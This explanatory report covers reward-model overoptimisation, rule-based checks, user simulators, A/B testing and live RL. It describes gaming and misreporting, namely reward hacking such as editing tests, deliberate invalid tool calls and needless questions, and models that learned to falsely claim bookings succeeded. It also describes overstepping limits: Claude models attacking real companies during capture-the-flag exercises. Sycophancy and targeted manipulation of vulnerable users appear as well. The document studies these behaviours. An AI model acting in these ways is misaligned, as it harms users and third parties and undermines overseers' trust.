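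If the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

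Some later methods train the language model directly on the pairwise choices, without a separate reward model, but they also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for RL also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. A correction for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

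### How far a set of comparisons goes

The 2022 formulas describe what happens as optimisation against a given reward model continues, but not how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the gain grows as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed and M is the number of comparisons.

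They derive this from a simplified model. Every possible response has a true quality, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing how good the responses are. However cleverly a policy uses the results, its average gain over the original policy is at most:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

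The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Because the qualities are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log N). (For N = 100, this bound is 3.03σ and the exact figure is 2.51σ.) The part with K is similar because a policy that stays within K nats can be about as selective as one that picks the best of e^K responses.

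Suppose p = 0.01 and K is ample. With 10,000 comparisons, 2pM is 200 and the limit is 3.26σ. With 1,000,000 comparisons, 2pM is 20,000 and the limit is 4.45σ. Using a hundred times as many comparisons raises the limit by just over a third, and doubling it from 3.26σ would take about 80 billion comparisons.

The formula also gives a point at which to stop optimising. The labels become the limiting factor at 5.3 nats (the best of about 550 responses) with 10,000 comparisons, and at 9.9 nats (the best of about 54,000) with 1,000,000. Beyond that point the limit stays flat because it assumes ideal use of the labels. With a real reward model, performance can fall, as the 2022 curves show.

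Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site and generated 300 pairs of responses to each, making 300,000 comparisons in all. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these. For each reward model, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They then fitted four curves to the results from ten dataset sizes. For the smallest reward model, the share of variation that each curve explained was:

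| Gain grows in proportion to | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

With exact labels, the proposed law explained 97 to 99% of the variation for all three sizes of reward model. With noisy labels, where about a third of the choices were reversed, it explained 95 to 96% for the two sizes tested.

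The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The proposed law fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models with exact labels, but not for the smallest.

In the theory, a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside the dataset, but the reward models in the experiment had never been trained on any of the test prompts, so the whole gain came from generalising to new text. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this ability, but nobody has measured p for a real reward model, and each fitted curve had two adjustable constants. The results therefore support the shape of the law more than the limits of 3.26σ and 4.45σ. A second method of optimisation gave similar results, but it only reweighted existing responses,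 so the law remains untested on a language model trained by RL.

### Limits, ensembles and fresh labels

The most common safeguard is to limit how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no more than stop the training early, since the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Ackermann and colleagues found a larger benefit. They trained three sizes of a language model to follow instructions, using preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the final responses. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's response to a reference response:

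| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL with no safeguard | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| RL with gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers already stopped the runs early, so the KL penalty must have helped in some other way too. Their own method, *gradient regularisation*, steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. They reason that a small change to a response rarely makes a large difference to its real quality, so a sharp peak in the score is probably an error. The method could still lead the policy to a broad region that the reward model overrates.

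*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls a KL limit a last-resort hedge, which reduces the damage from a faulty reward model by restricting what the policy can learn. The limit doesn't make the reward model more accurate. Improving the reward model, or at least finding out where it is unreliable, addresses the cause more directly.

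In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons. They then optimised either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method led to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Optimising the plain average still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, because a very high score from one reward model can pull up the average.

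Overoptimisation was harder to control in RL, where the ensembles reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Like the world models in an ensemble, the five reward models can still all make the same mistake.

Another remedy is to pause training, have the judge choose between responses from the current policy, refit the reward model and continue. This is the same idea as running a policy on the robot and retraining the world model on the new recordings. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting RL into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the gold score, if α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up. Their formula implies that the best achievable score is proportional to k, so four rounds would quadruple it.

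*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, each with new comparisons on 1,000 prompts judged by a gold model. After one round, the gold score collapsed below zero at a KL divergence of around 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

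Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it had more data. Training it on only the latest round's comparisons also clearly improved on the first round, without a larger dataset. Labels for the policy's current behaviour are therefore more useful than the same number of labels for its old behaviour.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original language model in every round and carrying over only the improved reward model. Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what the formula assumes, but it worked badly because overoptimised policies rarely recovered. Fresh labels corrected the reward model more easily than they corrected the policy.

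Developers can also update the reward model continuously. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) did so after every 64 choices between pairs of responses. The language model had 9 billion parameters, and a larger reward model simulated the human making the choices. For each prompt, the language model generated 16 responses, an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the choice for each possible pair, and the simulated human judged only the pair on which the networks' predictions differed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The paper also projects a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices, an extrapolation far beyond its data.

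The researchers also tried training the language model directly on the judge's choices as they came in. This did somewhat better than ordinary RLHF but clearly worse than the version with a reward model, probably because a reward model gets more use out of each choice. For every pair the judge compared, the language model trained on three further pairs that only the reward model had scored. So a model of the judge can be useful even when the judge is available throughout training, as long as new choices keep correcting it. On a robot arm, WorldSample gained from a similar combination of real practice and imagined data.

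### What a gold judge leaves out

The judge in all these experiments was a model. This makes the comparisons clean, since researchers can score every response and repeat a run exactly. But the experiments therefore measure only how far a reward model departs from the labels it learned from. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between the labels and what people want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

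Some experiments simulate human error with random noise. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels because human labellers agree only 60 to 75% of the time. Random errors average out as the dataset grows, but if most labellers share an error, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more labels make the reward model better at predicting that error.

The experiments also leave out persuasion. A policy might learn to write responses that make human judges believe something false and therefore rate the responses highly. The experiments treat the gold judge's score as the true score, so a response that fools the gold judge counts as good. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3-series models, which they thought too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger systems.

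The gold model and the smaller models are also similar kinds of network, so they may make similar mistakes. That would make the smaller models look more accurate than they would if humans were the judges. The location of the peak in a gold-score curve is therefore poor evidence of how many nats of optimisation are safe with real people, though the curve is good evidence that a peak can exist.

### Replacing the judge with a check

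For some tasks, a program can replace the judge by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or by running code against a set of tests. RL with this kind of score is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a reasoning model. The model received one reward for accuracy, based on known answers and test cases from programming competitions, and another for using the required format.

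DeepSeek chose rules because of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the same reason and adds that ordinary reward models have done little to improve performance on hard reasoning problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on RL for language models, also notes that a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, and that when training goes wrong, developers can work out exactly what the program was rewarding.

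Ackermann and colleagues compared a check with a judge on the same task. They trained two small language models on school-level maths problems. In one set of runs, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters graded each response from 1 to 5. The judge received the correct answer along with the problem, so it did not have to solve anything. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each trained model answered correctly:

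| Training | 0.5 billion, check | 0.5 billion, judge | 1.5 billion, check | 1.5 billion, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| RL with no safeguard | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| RL with gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a safeguard, the larger model lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems when trained with the judge. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fill their responses with brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge rewarded. The figures for the larger model come from single runs, but the smaller model shows the same pattern over three runs of each kind. A bigger judge would probably have been harder to exploit.

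The KL penalty helped in training against the judge but not against the check, and it limited how much the smaller model improved. This fits several developers' decision to drop the penalty when they train with rule-based rewards. If the score stays accurate however far the policy moves from its starting point, there is less reason to keep it close.

Some developers check answers with a trained model that decides if two answers match, because a simple rule may not recognise every form a correct answer can take. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to re-mark 1,000 responses at each stage of training. After about 450 rounds, the reward from one such model rose well above GPT-4o's marks, and those marks later fell steeply. The rewards from the other methods compared stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout.

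The direction of a checker's errors matters as well as their size. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks whose exact reward a program can calculate, so the researchers could introduce known faults and measure how much reward was lost compared with training on the exact score. On the original set of tasks, the loss rose with the size of the error 2.3 times as steeply when the checker was too generous as when it was too strict. The optimiser's curse would suggest this result, since an optimiser avoids options that the score underrates. When a developer is unsure about a borderline answer, it is usually safer to reject it.

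Many tasks have no such check. No program can decide if advice is tactful or an essay is interesting. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek combined rules with reward models to train its final reasoning model. The first stage of RL used only rules. The last stage covered all kinds of requests. It kept the rules for reasoning tasks and added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

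### Passing the check without doing the task

Running a program on tests closes the dynamics gap for the cases the tests cover, but passing them is still only a proxy for being useful. Suppose a language model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests contain three lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one passes every test but fails on any other list.

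*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a milder form in medical multiple-choice questions. The developers wanted the language model to reason first and then put its answer between special markers, and they rewarded correct answers in that format. Some responses gave the answer at the start with little reasoning, and others put the reasoning in the wrong place. The check could verify the chosen option but not the reasoning behind it, so a model that guesses among four options gets full reward a quarter of the time.

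When a reward has several parts, training can also favour the easiest one. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths experiments, the smaller model trained without a safeguard got a near-perfect format score but solved fewer problems than the one trained with gradient regularisation, which scored slightly lower on format.

The paper reports a related pattern on a harder set of maths problems, where correctness was the reward. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of training without a safeguard, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group of problems and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. The paper calls this reward hacking, but the changes are small and the answers to the easy problems were still correct, so the result is better evidence that an average score can hide a decline on hard problems than that the model cheated.

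Coding agents have more room to game a check because they can change files as well as write answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting the tests as a typical example, along with interfering with logs and other tools that developers use to monitor the agent. An agent that edits a failing test until it passes earns the same reward as one that fixes the program. Developers can block this by running the tests from a copy the agent can't change. They can also test on cases the agent has never encountered, which makes stored answers less useful, but the program still only has to work on the cases someone thought to include.

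## Studies of simulated users and of training on real users

A coding agent's program can run on a real computer during a test, but the test leaves out the person who asked for the program. People forget details, change their minds and lose patience, and the agent has to handle this. To test an agent in conversation, developers usually have a second language model play the user. This *user simulator* models the part of the real environment that is hardest to program.

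### Simulated customers and real ones

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, relies on a user simulator. In each task the simulated customer has a goal, such as returning an air purifier. The agent has a database, tools for changing it and a set of company rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the expected result.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 adults in the United States play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in its success rate came from the customers.

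The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the top ones. Its success rate was below 63.6% with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues think those four had trouble following their role instructions, and don't take the lower success rates as a sign of realism.

In the air purifier task, one person typed little more than a name and postcode, wasn't sure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote polite, complete sentences and finished in three. The same differences appeared across all the tasks:

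| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators also complained less when things went wrong. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. On an index of similarity to people that runs from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Some of its habits became more human, but others went past human levels, and its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

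Simulators often also rate the agent. GPT-5.1, the rater that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, overstated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The programmed check did not match people's judgement either. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Either could be wrong, because the check accepts only one final database state when other good solutions may exist, and a customer may not notice a mistake in the order.

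*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) reported that the choice of user simulator alone can change an agent's results by up to 9 percentage points. As the agent on 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o had a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five. The simulated success rate over all 18 tasks was therefore 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White American speakers of Standard American English, but 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

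The simulated success rate was close for the first group overall because errors at different difficulty levels cancelled out. Averaged across the levels, the error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Some of this error would occur even with a perfect simulator, because the agent may have failed a task five times in a row partly through bad luck. But both groups did tasks from the same set, so luck in the difficulty levels doesn't explain why the simulator was so much less accurate for one dialect than for the other.

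Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures from each group. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer usually caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A developer who relied on the simulator would spend too much time on how the agent carries out clear requests and too little on how it handles unclear ones.

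An agent that does well in such a test can use its tools, follow the rules and satisfy a patient customer who explains everything. Nobody has yet shown that it does as well with people who are terse, confused or annoyed, or that it succeeds equally often with all of them. The human studies don't fully settle this either, because the participants were playing a role and had no refund of their own at stake. Some models also behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

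A simulator that gets agents' success rates wrong could still rank the agents correctly, as Hickok's did for robot policies. Neither study tests this, because each paired its human customers with a single agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

### Testing ideas on users

Companies with many users can test a change on real people instead of simulated ones. In an *A/B test*, they randomly assign users to either the current version of a product or a changed one, then compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in results comes from the change or from chance. Companies can then choose changes by their measured effect on real users, and keep one that does better even if nobody understands why it works.

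These tests also provide a record of how well experts predict what users will respond to, since a team rarely builds a feature it expects to fail. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected estimates of how often tested ideas truly improve the measure of success:

| Company or product | Share of ideas that succeed |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% |
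| Airbnb Search | 8% |

In *The Real ROI of Experimentation*, Rydberg (2026) put the success rate of ideas tested at Spotify at about 12%. Many unsuccessful ideas do harm. Dmitriev (2016) reported that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft made no detectable difference and another third made things worse.

These figures are rough because the companies count success in different ways, and most come from mature products, where teams have already made the obvious improvements. They still show that a team's confidence in an idea is a poor substitute for a trial, at least when a trial is as easy to run as it is on a large website. They don't show that expertise is useless, because nobody compared the experts' ideas with random changes.

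Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested prediction more directly by asking fifteen experts and a language model which of two versions of a web page had won a real A/B test. The experts did no better than chance. The model did slightly better than chance on 330 tests, but on the half with statistically significant winners, its advantage could have been luck. Dooskin's company sells such predictions, so it had no reason to want a weak result.

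The experts largely agreed with one another, and so did language models with different prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the language models' agreement was 0.74 to 0.88 with one another but only about 0.2 with the real outcomes. They seem to share conventional wisdom about web design. As with an ensemble of reward models, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

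Selection on real outcomes is also subject to a version of the optimiser's curse. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really help. With common settings, a test detects 80% of the real improvements and wrongly passes 2.5% of the useless ideas. The company gets 80 true wins and about 22 false ones, so more than a fifth of its wins are false. If the tests have too few users and detect only 20% of the real improvements, more than half of the wins are false. Kohavi and colleagues recommend repeating any test with a surprising result.

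### Training a coding model on live use

In an A/B test, people think of the changes and users' behaviour selects among them. A company can also let an RL algorithm make the changes. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, first did this with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

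0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

For Cursor's Tab model, making a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones.

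Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code, runs commands and answers questions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL in simulated coding sessions that imitate real ones as closely as possible. But as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out, it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. They therefore added training on live use, in a repeating cycle:

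1. Release the current version and collect billions of tokens (pieces of text) from its interactions with users.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust the model's weights.
4. Run the new version through a set of tests, and release it if it has not become significantly worse.

The cycle takes only about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained. This matters because fresh feedback is more useful than old feedback, as Wolf and colleagues found.

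In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. These are the company's own measurements, published without sample sizes or margins of error. They support the claim that live training helped, but the tests did not compare it with the same effort spent on more simulated training. The first two measures are probably close to the signals the model trained on, so they would be slow to reveal a fault in those signals.

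### Two exploits of live rewards

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so training penalised failed attempts but not invalid calls. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

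The second exploit was asking needless questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it began to ask the user for clarification whenever an edit was risky. This is sometimes right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, so the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

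Both exploits work much like Tab's reward for staying silent. If a model loses reward for failing but not for doing nothing, it learns to do nothing on hard cases. This is the intended result for Tab, because an unwanted suggestion is a nuisance, but a programmer who has asked Composer to fix a bug needs it to try.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each exploit alerts developers to a problem they need to fix.

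The two cases support only part of this argument. Users who received broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their annoyance did not affect the reward. Staff noticed the excess questions because they were tracking how often the model made edits, a statistic separate from the reward. Staff can monitor a model this way in simulated training too. According to the Composer 2 report, Cursor noticed during such training that the model had begun to leave long reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, and it added rewards to correct such habits.

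The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. If it does, a higher reward means a better model, with simulated or real users. The difficult cases are those where users reward something that is bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

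The update had passed its A/B tests, in which a small number of users seemed to like it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of New York Times reporting, says that users of this version came back more often. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response over their impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

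The episode partly supports Cursor's argument, because real use exposed the fault quickly. After a public backlash, OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. But the ratings and the A/B tests had both been misleading, and people found the fault by looking at the behaviour itself. A simulated test designed to measure sycophancy could have caught it before release. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

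The episode shows that a version can do better in an A/B test on real users and still be worse for them. Like a reward model's score, user approval can keep rising after the quality of the responses has begun to fall. The update changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data.

### Models that learn to manipulate users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another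 setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.

Not everyone would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users respond well to it, as few as 2%. The model learned to identify this minority from hints in their background, encouraged their harmful plans, and gave everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would barely change. If an outcome gets worse by 50 points for 2% of users, the average falls by 1 point.

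The usual defences had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Language models played all the users in these experiments, so the evidence comes from a model of people. Williams and colleagues also decided which users would reward manipulation and gave them backgrounds hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users' vulnerability may be harder to detect. The experiments show what training can produce if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users do.

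### Pleased now, worse off later

Some harms show up in users' behaviour only after the test has ended. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, draw on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The participants agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely turns out to hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, for instance, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months in 95% of cases. But reversals do occur, especially with changes to the quality of content:

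| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook switched off some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a group of users | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

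The workshop participants thought published cases make reversals seem more common than they are, because reversals make better stories. But the Netflix comparison ended after two months, so it could not have detected an effect like the first one in the table.

Sometimes the measure is misleading from the start. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some users of the search engine Bing very poor results. These users each searched over 10% more because they had to try again, and revenue per user rose by over 30% because the advertisements looked more useful by comparison. An automatic system selecting for either number would have kept the bug. Kohavi and colleagues recommend instead counting how often people come back to the search engine, since satisfied users return more.

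That measure suits a search engine better than a chatbot. Users also came back more often to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and people can return to a product for years while it harms them. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

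This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because people who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more. The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Showing the prompt to a random half of these users could test whether long sessions cause harm, but the experiment would have to measure wellbeing directly. If it measured only time spent or return visits, a prompt that helped people could look like a failure.

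## Incidents in which AI treated the real world as a simulation

Companies deliberately run A/B tests and live training on real people, but in 2026 AI agents accidentally broke into real organisations' computers during security exercises that their developers thought were sealed off from the internet. The agents were skilled, but they kept doing what the exercise called for after they had left it.

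This is an example of *sim-to-real misgeneralisation*, in which a system carries over behaviour that earned reward or did no harm in simulation but is wrong in the real world. The system stays competent but follows a rule that suited only its training environment, so greater skill can make the failure more harmful. A robot that falls on wet vinyl because its simulator had the wrong friction has a different problem. It can no longer do what it learned to do, and greater skill would make a fall less likely.

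*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem in small video games. In one, CoinRun, a policy learned to jump over gaps and monsters to reach a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the policy still got past the gaps and monsters, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the far end. Going to the coin and going to the far end had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the intended rule. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

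The researchers could tell which rule the policy had learned because they had changed only one feature of the game. It is much harder to tell with a language model trained on a huge variety of tasks.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth.

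All four incidents happened in *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find hidden information, the flag. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in the released versions.

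| Model | What it did | How it described its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Simulated | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | The model stopped |
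| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and copied user data | Real, but part of the exercise | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target | Part of the exercise | The model used up its text allowance |

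Only the first two models described their surroundings as simulated. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but it assumed the company was taking part because the exercise network could reach the site and the names matched. In all four cases, the models treated anything within reach as part of the exercise, a rule that works well when the exercise is sealed.

A sealed exercise can also hide an objective gap. A score that counts only whether the model finds the flag matches what the developers want as long as the model can't harm anyone outside the exercise. On the open internet, the model can harm other people, and the score doesn't count that harm.

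### An honest mistake or biased reasoning

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents more a failure of the test set-up than of the models. The models had false information about the internet, and security exercises often include realistic details. The research model had also stopped once it realised its target was real, which fitted the idea that newer models behave better.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) adds two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its first account had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

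Much of the evidence for the new account comes from *resampling*. Researchers cut a transcript, edit the evidence in front of the model, let it continue many times, and count how often it takes the harmful step. Here they cut the transcript where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised how often the model wrote that it might be, from about 11% of continuations to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of continuations either way. If a mistaken belief had been the only cause, weakening that belief should have made the model more cautious.

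The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because the edits may not have changed the model's conclusion much. When Anthropic asked afterwards whether real people or systems might be affected, the model acknowledged this in 17% of continuations with the edits and 10% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. A message stating outright that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

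In a second test, separate copies of Mythos 5 read each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation and judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Some of this difference arises because the copies were asked directly, whereas the original model often didn't address the question. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including the false statement about internet access.

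It's harder to find an innocent explanation for how Mythos 5's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand steps later, that figure was near zero, even though the model had seen much more evidence that the internet was real.

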